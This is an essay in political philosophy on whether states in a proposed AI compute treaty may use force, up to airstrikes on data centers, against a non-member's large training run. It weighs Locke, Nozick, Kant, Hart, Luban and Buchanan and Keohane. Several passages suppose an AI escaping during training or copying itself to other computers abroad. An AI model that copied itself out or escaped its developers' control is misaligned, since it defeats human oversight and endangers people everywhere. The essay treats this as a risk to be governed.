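John Locke made the basic point in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). A country's laws get their authority from its own people's consent, so they should have no hold on a visiting foreigner. Yet every country punishes foreigners who commit murder there. Locke concluded that people have a right to stop and punish attackers before any government exists. Applied to State N, the argument is:

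1. Anyone may use necessary force to stop someone from killing innocent people.
2. This right does not depend on the attacker's having accepted any rule.
3. State N's training run threatens to kill people in every country.
4. Therefore anyone may use necessary force to stop the run.

Few people would deny the first two premises. The third is much harder to establish, because the run only might kill people. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, considered a simple test for such cases. Multiply the probability of harm to a person (p) by the size of the harm (h). The action violates that person's rights if the result reaches some fixed value (v):

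p × h ≥ v

He could not find a principled value for v. Believers in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, but setting v that low would rule out driving a car.

The test also gives an odd result for extinction risks. Suppose State N's run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person would face about the same risk as from driving a few hundred miles, which nobody may use force to prevent, but the expected number of deaths would be about 8,000. At 5% the problem disappears, because nobody may expose a stranger to that high a chance of death. The case for force therefore depends heavily on a probability that experts dispute.

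Whether a country may use force to prevent a harm depends on more than how likely the harm is. Nozick asks why a country may strike first at an enemy that is about to attack, but not at a neighbor that is merely growing stronger. If country Y spins a roulette wheel with a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of a war on country X, X may use force to stop it. X may not do so if Y is only arming, even with the same 2.5% chance that Y will attack one day, because someone in Y still has to make a wrong decision and may never make it.

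This distinction applies differently to the two main fears about ASI. If an AI might escape during training, the harm could occur without anyone making a further decision, so the run is like the roulette wheel. If the members fear that State N will use its AI to dominate other countries, the run is more like arming, and they would have to wait. The members also could not attack a half-built data center, which is harmless until someone trains a model in it, unless it was a planned step toward a run that was itself wrong.

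If the argument from defence works, the right to stop State N exists independently of the treaty, and a state that had signed nothing would have it too. Nozick argues more generally that a group has only the rights its members already had as individuals.

A treaty could still change the facts that the right of defence depends on. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky writes that shutting down 5% of AI research today would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. On his premises, bombing one data center now would achieve almost nothing because other companies would carry on, and force that cannot avert a harm is not defence against it. But once the treaty's members had stopped their own large training runs, stopping State N might prevent the disaster. This is a good answer to the worry that the defence argument would also justify bombing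 data centers in Virginia today.

### Nozick's independents and what the members would owe

Nozick's own discussion of outsiders is closer to State N's case. He was answering anarchists such as the economist Murray Rothbard, who thought that even a state that only protects people's rights must violate some of them, as Mack explains in an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick imagines a territory without a government, where most people pay a private association to protect them. A few "independents" refuse to join and punish wrongdoers themselves, perhaps after consulting tea leaves. His argument runs as follows:

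1. People may defend themselves against serious risks, including the risk that someone will punish them by an unreliable method.
2. They may authorize an association to exercise this right for them.
3. The association may therefore stop independents from using unreliable methods on its clients.
4. Some of those independents would never have harmed anyone, so the association must compensate them for the disadvantages it imposes.

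The compute treaty's members would be the association, and State N's training run would be the unreliable method. The comparison helps the members because the independents never consented either. It also limits them, since Nozick thinks people may forbid only methods much riskier than their own. MIRI's draft lets members apply for permission to train large medical models. If State N trained such a model with the same safeguards, the members could not forbid it merely because State N was an outsider.

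The members would also have to know enough about the training run before using force. Nozick holds that if an action would violate someone's rights unless a certain fact were true, nobody may take it without first checking that fact from the best feasible position. Bombing State N would violate its people's rights unless the run was dangerous. A member that relied on the draft's presumption about large runs would have checked only the run's size, not whether it was dangerous.

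The most distinctive part of Nozick's argument is that people who forbid a risky activity must sometimes compensate the person they stop. His example is an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. Almost everyone drives, this driver might never have hurt anyone, and without a car he has to pay for taxis. The others must make up for that disadvantage, measured against a normal life rather than the best life he could have had. He cannot charge them the most they would pay for their safety. Nozick does not think people owe anything to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a factory owner whose neighbors block a dangerous manufacturing process.

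Suppose State N paid $300 million for its chips and expected the model to earn $500 million more than any model within the treaty's limit. The members then destroy the chips.

| What State N loses | Do the members owe it? | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from the large model | No, since they have given up such models too | None of the $500 million |
| Ordinary use of the chips, such as running older models | Yes, since they keep this use themselves | Up to $300 million, or equivalent computing |
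| The chance to seek a medical exception | Yes, while members have that chance | A way to apply, or access to the resulting models |
| The price it could have demanded for stopping | No | Nothing |

Putting State N back where it would have been without the attack would cost $800 million. Compensating it only for its disadvantages would cost $300 million at most, plus the value of the medical exception. The bill would be much smaller if the members interrupted the run and left the chips intact. No payment could compensate anyone the attack killed.

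The members might find it cheapest to compensate State N with supervised computing power and a way to apply for exceptions, rather than with money. Nozick similarly expects the association to protect independents against its own clients, because it has taken away their means of protecting themselves. MIRI's draft instead cuts off chip sales to outsiders and reserves exceptions for parties. Its conditions for Protective Actions do not include compensating the state attacked. Nozick would condemn such a scheme, because he rejects any preventive restraint without adequate compensation.

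His argument has a weakness that matters even more between states. The association claims only a right that everyone has, to stop methods that really are unreliable. But because it is the strongest, in practice "it acts correctly by its own lights" and nobody can correct it. The United States and China would be in that position under MIRI's draft. State N might sincerely believe that the two countries' supervised AI work was the greater danger. On this theory, it would have the same right to stop them but not the power.

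### Kant on neighbors without a common law

Immanuel Kant offers the members something more ambitious, a right to make outsiders accept a common law. He sets it out in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) and *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797):

1. People who live side by side cannot avoid affecting one another.
2. Without a common judge, each person acts on their own view of what is right, so nobody is secure, even if everyone means well.
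3. A person who stays in this lawless condition wrongs the neighbors by leaving them insecure, even before harming anyone.
4. The neighbors may therefore compel that person to join them under a common law or to move away.

Kant's argument seems to fit ASI very well. If an AI trained anywhere could kill people everywhere, then all states are neighbors, and State N cannot move away from the others. The argument applies even if State N is not malicious, because Kant's problem arises even among people of good will.

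Kant himself refused to extend the argument to states. He thought other states had no right to force a state under a wider constitution because, unlike an individual without a government, it already has a lawful constitution at home. He proposed a voluntary league to keep the peace. He also feared that a world government would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

Two other passages in Kant support opposite conclusions about whether states may attack a growing power. In 1797 he wrote that, as long as states have no common law, a weaker state may attack a stronger one whose growing power menaces it. The United States and China could hardly present themselves as the weaker side, unless State N's AI was about to reverse the balance of power. In 1795 he had considered a plan by smaller states to attack a growing power together, and rejected it because they could not announce it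 without prompting that power to strike first. A public promise to bomb outsiders' data centers has a similar problem, since State N might respond by hiding its chips or acquiring nuclear weapons.

Some later philosophers think Kant should have gone further. In a 1995 essay for the bicentenary of *Perpetual Peace*, Jürgen Habermas argued that a league whose members can leave at will cannot secure a lasting peace, and that international law needs the power to bind governments. Pauline Kleingeld defended Kant in 2004, arguing that forcing a people into a federation overrides their political self-government and, if the federation is less just than their own state, could destroy the lawful freedom they already have.

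Even if Habermas is right, the argument does not support Article XII. It would let the members compel State N to join them in a legal order with common laws and a judge who belongs to neither side, and State N could demand the same of them. Under MIRI's draft, two governments run the Executive Council and outsiders have no right to a hearing, so bombing State N's data center would enforce one side's judgment without creating a common judge. A Kantian could much more easily support pressing State N to join a fair international court than punishing it for staying out of one that other states control.

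### Fair play and benefits nobody asked for

Members of a compute treaty would give up profitable training runs, which would make State N safer. H. L. A. Hart argued in his 1955 essay *Are There Any Natural Rights?* that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from it. On this view, State N owes the members similar restraint. The members would then add that they may enforce this duty.

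Nozick replies with a story about a neighborhood that finds a public address system. Each resident runs it for a day, playing music and telling stories. You have enjoyed some of it from your window, and after 138 days your turn comes. He thinks you have no duty to give up your day, since you never asked for the entertainment and may think a year of it is not worth one day of your time. He likewise thinks people cannot throw books into your house and then demand payment.

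Nozick argues that even if the benefit outweighs the burden, you might want the neighbors to adopt a different program, and taking your turn would make theirs harder to change. State N could raise the same objection, since it might want a treaty that gives small countries votes and chips, and fear that joining the existing one would entrench American and Chinese control.

John Rawls accepted a narrower version of Hart's principle. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the duty arises only if the arrangement is just and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits. This version covers a treaty member that cheats, because it accepted supervised chips and other members' promises. It may also cover a state that joined, bought chips and then left. It does not cover State N, because State N cannot decline protection from ASI.

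George Klosko argued in 1992 that some public goods, such as national defence, are so indispensable that people owe a fair share of the burden of providing them, even if they never accepted them. Protection from extinction would be an excellent example. But Klosko also requires that the good be worth the burden and that benefits and burdens be fairly shared. A state that never joined the treaty may think the danger is small. It may also object that a limit on training preserves the lead of countries that built large models before the treaty. India made a similar objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

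A duty of fairness would still not show that the members may enforce it with bombs. Nozick points out that you can owe someone a duty without their having a right to force you to perform it. The usual response to a free rider is to withhold benefits, which the members could do by refusing to sell State N chips. They would say that State N is doing more than free riding, because its training run could destroy the safety the treaty is meant to provide. If so, their complaint is that State N endangers them, which is the argument from defence.

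### Force that people can predict and avoid

In 2023 Yudkowsky compared enforcement of an AI ban to lawful policing. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* develops the idea. Yudkowsky wrote it after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and its main purpose is to persuade people who fear ASI not to commit violence. It also defends states' use of force against countries outside a ban:

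1. Force that people can predict and avoid, from a short list of known sources, differs morally from violence that may come from anyone at any time.
2. An ASI built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so a ban has to apply everywhere.
3. The great powers can tell every country in advance what they will not tolerate, and any country can avoid force by not doing it.
4. Force under such a ban is therefore lawful in form, unlike banditry or terrorism.

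The first premise has merit. A government that knows the limit and the penalty, and can easily comply, is much better off than one that a rival might bomb on a whim. Yudkowsky also thinks the burden is small, since hardly anyone wants to spend billions of dollars on an illegal data center. Clear warnings might also prevent a war. Yudkowsky suggests that Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 partly because he misread how other countries would respond.

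But using force predictably does not give someone the right to use it. A gangster who collects protection money on the first of every month is predictable, and shopkeepers can avoid violence by paying, but he has no right to threaten them. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a gunman's victim is obliged to hand over the money, in the sense that refusing would be foolish, but has no obligation to do so. Similarly, if State N knows the members will bomb it unless it stops, it has a strong reason to stop, but the threat alone does not give it a duty to obey them.

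Yudkowsky concedes part of this. He writes that laws can be bad, and that a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest may suffer a perfectly predictable injustice. His reason for a worldwide ban also suggests that consent matters. He would let customers and the company decide about a product that endangers only willing customers, and would leave a product that harms bystanders to local law. He says a product that kills people on the other side of the planet is a matter for "international negotiations and treaties". Negotiation is a way to get a state's agreement, which State N has not given.

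Readers raised related objections in the comments. One argued that the difference between rule-governed and chaotic force is not the same as the difference between states and everyone else, since states can ignore the rules too. The reader cited Parliament's war against Charles I, which they thought legitimate because the king had violated established norms. Another reader, who lives in Russia, described public laws so broad that everyone breaks them, so the authorities can punish whomever they choose and nobody can avoid the violence by obeying.

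MIRI's draft treaty has a milder form of that second problem. The limit can change overnight, and members may attack a state based on intentions they infer. To meet Yudkowsky's own standard, the treaty would need a stable limit, a direct warning and time to comply.

Those changes would have removed one of State N's complaints, that it never had a fair chance to avoid the attack. The members would still need a reason why State N had to give up its run. Yudkowsky's reason is that the run might kill everyone. His argument therefore works best as a condition on defensive force, and it fails to give one group of states authority over another. He would apply it even to a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea, where the warning matters more but the claim to authority is no stronger.

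### Self-determination and the case against preventive war

State N is also a community that governs itself. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a people has to win and keep its own freedom, and that outsiders usually cannot do this for it. Michael Walzer built on Mill in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), arguing that a state's decisions about its weapons and alliances are normally an exercise of self-determination, and that other states may not treat them as attacks. The same seems to be true of State N's decision to build a data center.

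This argument is strong against members who want to choose State N's economic policy or government, but weaker against members who fear for their own lives, because a community's right to govern itself does not include a right to risk everyone else's survival. But if the members alone judge whether State N is taking that risk, its people lose control over a major national decision to governments they cannot vote out.

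Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, puts less weight on sovereignty. He argues that a rule allowing preventive war would permit far too many wars if most states followed it. India and Pakistan could attack each other whenever either saw a favorable moment, and so could North Korea and Japan. Leaders would have to guess at distant threats, even though reasonable people disagree about such threats and fear impairs judgment. Once a war had begun, nobody could learn whether the guess was right.

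The rule would also create some of the threats it was meant to prevent. If your rival is allowed to attack you because it fears you, you have a reason to fear your rival and to attack first. Luban adds that dishonest governments would exaggerate threats, as he thinks American leaders did over Iraq, but his other objections apply even if every government is sincere. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose new institutions to control such abuses, but a sincere mistake about ASI could still start a war.

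A rule limited to large training runs would permit fewer wars than the rule Luban attacks. Few countries could build a data center like State N's, and governments can count chips more reliably than they can judge a rival's intentions. But his worry about judgment still applies in full, because governments cannot tell from a chip count how dangerous the resulting AI will be. If the members bombed State N and no catastrophe followed, the two sides would still disagree about whether the strike had prevented one.

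Luban accepts preventive war in one situation, against a rogue state that poses a grave threat. His model is Germany in the 1930s, where Hitler had openly praised aggression and practised violence for years before he rearmed. Luban would allow only the threatened country to act, and only against a physical danger to its people and territory. He therefore doubts that his exception covered the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Shue (2005) nevertheless read the article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy, so readers can easily mistake a narrow exception for a general permission.

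State N would probably fall outside the exception. It has no record of aggression, and breaking a limit it never accepted does not make it a rogue. Luban also requires the gravity of the threat to come from the target's deliberate acts. State N starts its run on purpose, but if an AI escaped, the harm would be an accident. The requirement that only the threatened country may act would not restrain any treaty member, since each could say that ASI threatened its own people.

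Luban and Nozick disagree about accidental dangers. Luban thinks they are a poor reason for a preventive attack, because an aggressor's intentions help to justify one. Nozick thinks others may stop a danger if it can cause harm without any further decision. Nozick has the better view of a single training run that is likely to go wrong. A person in the path of a runaway truck may disable it whether or not the driver meant any harm. But Luban is asking which rule governments should follow, and governments cannot recognize a dangerous training run as easily as a pedestrian recognizes a runaway truck.

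An attack on a data center could also harm the people inside. On the traditional view, soldiers and civilians become legitimate targets only by actively posing a threat. A passage quoted in Mises Review concludes that preventive war is "necessarily indiscriminate", because it begins before there are any legitimate targets. McMahan, in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, agrees with most of Doyle's proposals for dealing with threats that are not yet imminent. But he thinks Doyle largely overlooks an important moral constraint, which Doyle only hints at in saying that justified self-defence requires a "responsible party". An engineer who knowingly continues a reckless run after a warning has some responsibility for the danger, while a cleaner or a night guard has none. Since the treaty members' purpose is to stop the computation, they could reduce this problem by disabling machines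 and giving people time to leave.

### The argument that remains

The members are left with a narrow right of defence. It does not come from the treaty, and it holds only if four things are true:

1. The training run itself, and not just some later use of the model, has a substantial chance of killing people in other countries.
2. State N has had a clear warning, access to the evidence and a realistic way to avoid the attack.
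3. Stopping the run would probably prevent the harm, because no one else is running the same risk.
4. The members compensate State N for what they take from it beyond the dangerous run.

They could then stop the run if nothing less harmful would work. They would have no right to govern State N, punish it for staying out, or attack every run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty helps with the second and third conditions, since it can publish a limit and stop the members' own runs. Kant and Hart add reasons to offer State N a fair place in the arrangement and for State N to accept one, but neither establishes a right to bomb it for refusing.

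Most of the disagreement is about the first condition. Yudkowsky thinks ASI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so for him the only question is whether this run might produce it. Others will want evidence that State N's run is more dangerous than the many runs of its size that companies have already completed without a catastrophe.

State N's government might examine the same evidence and honestly reach the opposite conclusion. Nozick considers the problem acute when two groups each trust their own methods and believe the other group's methods are very dangerous. A neutral party can urge them to accept some fair procedure, but each may believe that a ruling against it would be worse than fighting, and one of them may be right.

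## Who may decide, on what evidence and on what terms

Other states would share any right of defence that the treaty's members have. State N could invoke it against the members' supervised projects, and a third country could invoke it against either side. John Locke, whose argument for punishing foreigners helps the members, also thought it unreasonable for people to judge their own cases. The members need a reason for other states to accept their judgment over State N's.

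The treaty's members could support their claim to decide by citing their numbers, their own restraint and the expertise of their technical body. Their restraint helps their case somewhat, because countries that have given up large training runs are less likely to be attacking a competitor for profit. Their numbers matter less if most members rely on American or Chinese intelligence about State N. Expertise matters most, but the technical body would know the members' projects from inside and State N's mainly from satellites and informers. None of this makes the members impartial. They would have a better claim to decide if they followed a procedure that made mistakes less likely and held them liable for any they made.

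### Buchanan and Keohane's procedure for preventive force

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane designed such a procedure in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), written soon after the invasion of Iraq. They mean military action against a harm that is neither under way nor imminent. They think it can be right, for the sake of the basic rights of people in every country, but only under rules that hold governments accountable. Their scheme has these steps:

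1. A state that wants to use preventive force enters into a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees in advance to an impartial review.
3. If it goes ahead, the reviewers later check whether its statements were accurate and its force proportionate. They also check the statements of states that opposed the action.
4. The attackers face penalties if the review goes against them, and the opponents face penalties if it vindicates the attackers.
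5. If the Security Council blocks the action, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own hearings and reviews.

Some of the details deal with ways a powerful state might cheat. It could promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so *The Preventive Use of Force* suggests that it deposit assets beforehand, as the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis required. A permanent member could veto a report on its own war, so the Council would agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, which means nine votes would be enough and no veto would apply. Article 51 of the UN Charter already requires a state that acts in self-defence to report to the Council, but the state writes its own report and the article sets no penalty for a bad one.

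Under this scheme, the United States would have to present its evidence that State N was building ASI, deposit perhaps $800 million to cover State N's chips and expected profit, and accept an investigation afterwards. If the investigators found a well-guarded translation model instead, State N would collect the money.

A powerful state might accept these terms because acting without approval is expensive. The UN Security Council authorized the 1991 Gulf War, and countries other than the United States paid about 80% of its cost. The Council did not authorize the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in the first months afterward the United States was paying over 80% of the cost itself. The two wars differed in other ways, but allies seem more willing to pay for a war they consider legitimate.

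### What a review could and could not establish

Banta (2018) counts this scheme among the most sophisticated proposals for preventive war that respect the equal worth of all people. The scheme would work less well for ASI than for Iraq, where inspectors could look for the forbidden weapons that the American government claimed Iraq had. Investigators in State N could examine the chips, the code and the company's own test results, but they could not find out whether the finished AI would have escaped. Because nobody could disprove a bare claim that the run had threatened humanity, the members would have to make claims that someone could check, such as that an earlier version had tried to copy itself to other computers and that managers had ordered the training to continue.

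The penalties would also fall unevenly. If the Council blocked a strike and State N's AI then killed everyone, nobody would be left to punish the states that had blocked it, so they would face penalties only after a smaller accident. Losing its $800 million deposit would not deter a government that sincerely believed it was saving the world. It might deter one that was using ASI as a pretext or had not checked its facts, which is a good reason to require the deposit.

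*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply to the proposal, objects that anyone who wants to justify such an attack must show that the target is morally liable to it, even though the target has done nothing aggressive. A fair hearing does not make the target liable. Buchanan and Keohane's original article cites the law of conspiracy, under which courts punish people for planning a crime before anyone commits it. But conspirators intend the crime, while State N may intend only to build a useful product. The members would have to show that State N was knowingly imposing a grave risk on other people. A hearing would help them show this, because State N could not plead ignorance after seeing the evidence.

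A coalition of democracies is a poor fallback for a compute treaty. It would exclude China, one of the two governments meant to lead the treaty, and using it could be dangerous. *The Preventive Use of Force* quotes the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse that shuts down the Council when the great powers are in sharp conflict. If the coalition bypassed the veto to attack a Russian ally, it could start the kind of great-power war that the veto was meant to prevent.

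Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of the coalition, partly because Russia and China would see it as an alliance against them. They preferred agreements in which a democracy authorizes chosen partners to intervene if someone overthrows it by force. These agreements depend on the target's consent, so the members could not use them against State N, which has not consented.

### When an international body has the right to rule

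Two years later, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) asked what gives bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) a right to make rules. A legitimate body, in their sense, is morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience. The people and states it addresses also have a reason to comply whether or not they like a particular rule.

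Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that the consent of states settles whether a global institution is legitimate. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no moral authority to pass on to an institution, and a rule that every state must agree would give tyrannies a veto. Consent may also be barely voluntary, since a weak country that stays out of the WTO suffers serious costs. This argument helps the treaty's members, because State N's refusal would not by itself make their institution illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane do presume that a global institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but not of every one, and they point out that Switzerland joined the UN only in 2002.

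They also look for an institution that does not persistently violate basic human rights, provides benefits that states could not get without it, and does what it says it does. Because outsiders can rarely check these things directly, the institution must release reliable information, give public reasons for its important decisions, and let outsiders challenge its goals and the choice of whom it answers to. The more of these tests it passes, and the more fully, the stronger its claim. It does not have to be perfectly just, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support.

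Accountability helps only if it is owed to the right people. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been accountable to its biggest donors, which does little for the people its policies affect.

They also set a lower standard than the usual one for states, reasoning that global institutions generally do not wield coercive power. A treaty body that met this standard would have a good claim to set limits and impose trade restrictions. It would need more to justify an airstrike, and the hearings and reviews in the 2004 scheme are a reasonable minimum.

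### How the draft's council measures up

| Test | What MIRI's draft provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent of democracies | Aims for wide membership, but the United States and China can amend the treaty for everyone | Uncertain |
| Respect for basic rights | Force must be necessary and proportionate | Passes on paper |
| Benefits unavailable elsewhere | A worldwide halt to the development of ASI | Strong, if MIRI is right about ASI |
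| Conduct that matches its stated purpose | Forbids attacks for territory, resources or regime change | Depends on two governments |
| Public reasons | A statement of each attack's purpose, targets and conditions for ending | Partial, since it need not include evidence |
| Answering to those affected | Review by the two-state council, with no right to a hearing for outsiders | Fails |

The last result is the most serious, because the two governments would control almost every office that might correct them. They appoint and can recall the Director-General, they fund the coalition's regular budget, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. The draft's rules for ending an attack are better than none, but State N cannot invoke them. If it stopped its run on the fifth day of a cyber campaign, it would have to hope that its opponents noticed and agreed.

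The United States and China are rivals, so neither would readily let the other invent a threat, a strength of the small council that Scher and colleagues do not stress. But the draft lets a member attack without asking the council first, so this rivalry could restrain a member only after the attack. The two countries also share an interest in keeping any third country behind them.

The members could fix much of this while giving up little more than the power to clear themselves of wrongdoing. If State N paused the training, they could give it the same five days to explain itself that accused members get. Alternatively, they could hold the hearing while the data center was still under construction. A panel that included scientists from countries outside the treaty could hear both sides and review any attack afterwards.

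### What a run above the limit proves

At a hearing, State N might accept every fact about its chips and still deny that they endangered anyone. Many experts would support it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That number is alarming, but most respondents gave a lower chance or no such answer. The question was also about AI in general, not about whether the 10²⁵ FLOP run that State N plans would produce anything so powerful.

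The draft gets around this difficulty by presuming that an unauthorized run above the limit aims at ASI. That inference is weak, judging by the drafters' own figures. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit of 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. If State N repeated one of those runs exactly, the members would have to presume that it was trying to build an AI capable of destroying humanity. Yet Scher and colleagues say they chose 10²⁴ partly because it is below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous with current algorithms.

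Suppose that companies had trained 75 such models, and that each run had carried the same independent risk of catastrophe. The chance of completing all 75 safely would have been:

- with a 4% risk per run, 0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 0.05
- with a 1% risk per run, 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 0.47

The record therefore makes a risk as high as 4% look unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against a risk of 1%, which would mean 80 million expected deaths across the whole human population. Even the evidence against a 4% risk is limited, because State N might use better algorithms than the earlier developers, and because nobody would be alive to count a run that had killed everyone. Past runs show that exceeding the limit is usually harmless, but not that State N's run is safe.

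The drafters can fairly reply that nobody knows where the danger begins. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it. A limit that seems too cautious now might also soon seem about right as algorithms improve. If they triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, then in three years State N's 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

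This is a strong argument for a low limit, but a breach does not prove danger. A city may set a low speed limit near a school because it cannot tell which driver will hit a child. Police may stop a driver who exceeds that limit, but they may not shoot someone for speeding. Similarly, a run above 10²⁴ FLOP would justify asking State N for an explanation and refusing to sell it more chips, but would not by itself justify using force.

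If State N refused to explain anything, the members could reasonably become more suspicious. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to someone selling a used car who will not let a mechanic examine it, and the comparison applies to State N as well as to the council. But State N might have good reason to keep out American and Chinese inspectors, who could pass its secrets to competitors. If it offered to admit Swiss or Brazilian inspectors instead, its refusal would no longer be much evidence of guilt.

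Force should require evidence about the particular run, such as how earlier versions behaved in tests, what safeguards the company uses, and whether its own engineers have objected. The draft could help obtain this evidence because it promises protection and asylum to people who report activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, and testimony from an engineer from State N would be better evidence than satellite images.

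But the members cannot wait for certainty. *The Preventive Use of Force* notes that Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but that stopping it had become harder. With State N, the decisive evidence might be that an AI had already copied itself abroad. A workable standard would require scientists who do not answer to either side to find that this run has a substantial chance of killing people in other countries. The UN's scientific panel on AI could do this if governments gave it access. If the panel split evenly, the members would find it hard to call State N's view merely reckless.

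### Whether refusing the treaty counts against State N

The members would probably add that State N could have joined. Whether this is a good answer depends on the terms they offered. Under MIRI's draft, State N would keep its data center and could continue running existing models there under supervision. It could buy more chips, apply for exceptions and use the disputes procedure. It would also be safer from other countries' AI projects, which may be the largest benefit.

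In return, State N would give up its large run and need American and Chinese approval for any run above 10²² FLOP, an amount of computation its chips could do in about 42 minutes. The technical body would pass everything it learned to those two governments, so State N's companies would expose their methods to the home countries of their strongest competitors. State N would also need the council's consensus to buy chip-making machines.

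A freeze would also preserve the existing gap between countries. Countries that already have the 50 to 100 models above the limit could keep using them, while State N could never train its own. The draft's testing rules do not give members access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. State N could download some good models for free, but it would depend on foreign owners for the rest.

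States without nuclear weapons have made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century. Most members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for a share in peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognized nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The five still have their weapons, and many countries that accepted these terms have since backed a complete ban on nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration.

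Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can answer that 191 parties joined anyway, because a country gains a great deal when its neighbors cannot build nuclear weapons. A compute treaty would be fairer in one respect, since it would forbid everyone, including the strongest states, to build ASI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under such a treaty. But the two countries running it would be the ones with the most to protect.

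The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer shows how to deal with unequal starting points. It restricted trade with non-members, much as a compute treaty would, but it gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for substitutes. China and India joined after governments had agreed on the fund, and eventually every country did. A compute treaty could not safely give latecomers ten years of unrestricted training, but it could give them a guaranteed share of supervised computing, help in using it, access to approved models and votes on changes to the limit. The draft presumes approval for chip sales between members, which does little to help countries that cannot afford the chips.

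If State N turned down an offer like that, it could hardly complain later that the members had excluded it. If it turned down MIRI's present terms, its refusal would show very little, since a government might share all of MIRI's fears about ASI and still object to the council. But an unfair offer would not entitle State N to endanger other people. If its run really had a substantial chance of killing them, it would have to stop, however badly the members had treated it. The unfairness would weaken the members' claim to govern State N and strengthen State N's claim to compensation.

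The members could also offer State N terms short of membership, like those Taiwan has accepted for nuclear inspections. Few governments recognize Taiwan as a state, but it allows the inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan also makes most of the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

### An agency with a narrow mandate

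State N would find it easier to accept an agency with only one power than the body in MIRI's draft, which would limit training, oversee chip factories, and restrict research on better algorithms and more efficient chips. To verify the research restrictions, that body could arrange interviews with researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might keep the limits in place until they have dealt with problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power, so a country that joined to prevent extinction could remain bound because of a dispute about jobs.

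A narrow mandate also makes abuse easier to see. If an agency may act only against training runs that threaten mass death, everyone can tell when it starts protecting someone's market share. Abuse is harder to spot when the agency's task is to manage AI in general, because it can defend almost any decision as part of that task.

The drafters would answer that a narrow agency would fail. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, inspectors who now monitor clusters of more than 16 chips would have to lower that threshold to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years to keep the same control. Before long they would have to monitor home computers. The drafters see limits on research as a way to avoid this, though an unwelcome one.

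Their argument supports broad powers over states that have agreed to them. To deal with states that have not joined, the members could create a separate agency to investigate whether a particular training run threatens people abroad. The agency would ask State N for access, consider its response and publish the findings. It could not regulate State N's research, approve its chip purchases or order an attack. Its findings would give the Security Council and other governments better evidence than the attacker's own claims.

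State N might still fear that an unfavorable report would lead to airstrikes, since Israel attacked Iran in 2025 the day after the IAEA board's finding. The members could reduce that fear by promising not to use force while inspectors were at work and State N had paused its run.

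## Whether force would be necessary and proportionate

Suppose an independent panel finds that State N's run has a substantial chance of killing people in other countries. The treaty's members would still have no good reason to bomb the data center if a less harmful method would stop the run, or if the attack would probably do more harm than it prevented. The law of self-defence contains similar conditions, but a government would need to consider both questions even if its lawyers had approved the attack.

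The run lasts only 29 days, which leaves little time for anything slower than a threat. Preparing for it takes much longer, because State N has to buy 10,000 chips, put up a building, secure the electricity and hire engineers who can train a large model. The members could act at each stage. If they waited until the run began, they would be partly to blame for having so few options.

### Keeping chips from State N

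Almost no country can make advanced AI chips alone, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that the supply depends on a few companies. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the chips' smallest features. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. If these companies' home governments agreed to cut off State N, it could not buy the best hardware unless China supplied it.

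An embargo would also slowly shrink State N's existing stock of chips, because it could not replace those that failed. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in chips or their memory had interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s about 220 times. At that rate, State N's run would be interrupted about 70 times. Many of these faults would not destroy a chip, so a stock of 10,000 could last for years. An embargo is therefore much more useful before State N buys its chips than afterwards.

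How well an embargo would work now depends partly on China. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia made but twenty times what State N needs. If China joined the treaty, the embargo would cover Huawei's chips. If it stayed out, State N would have a supplier. CNAS (2026) described American policymakers in September as still deciding how, or whether, to restrict China's own access to advanced chips.

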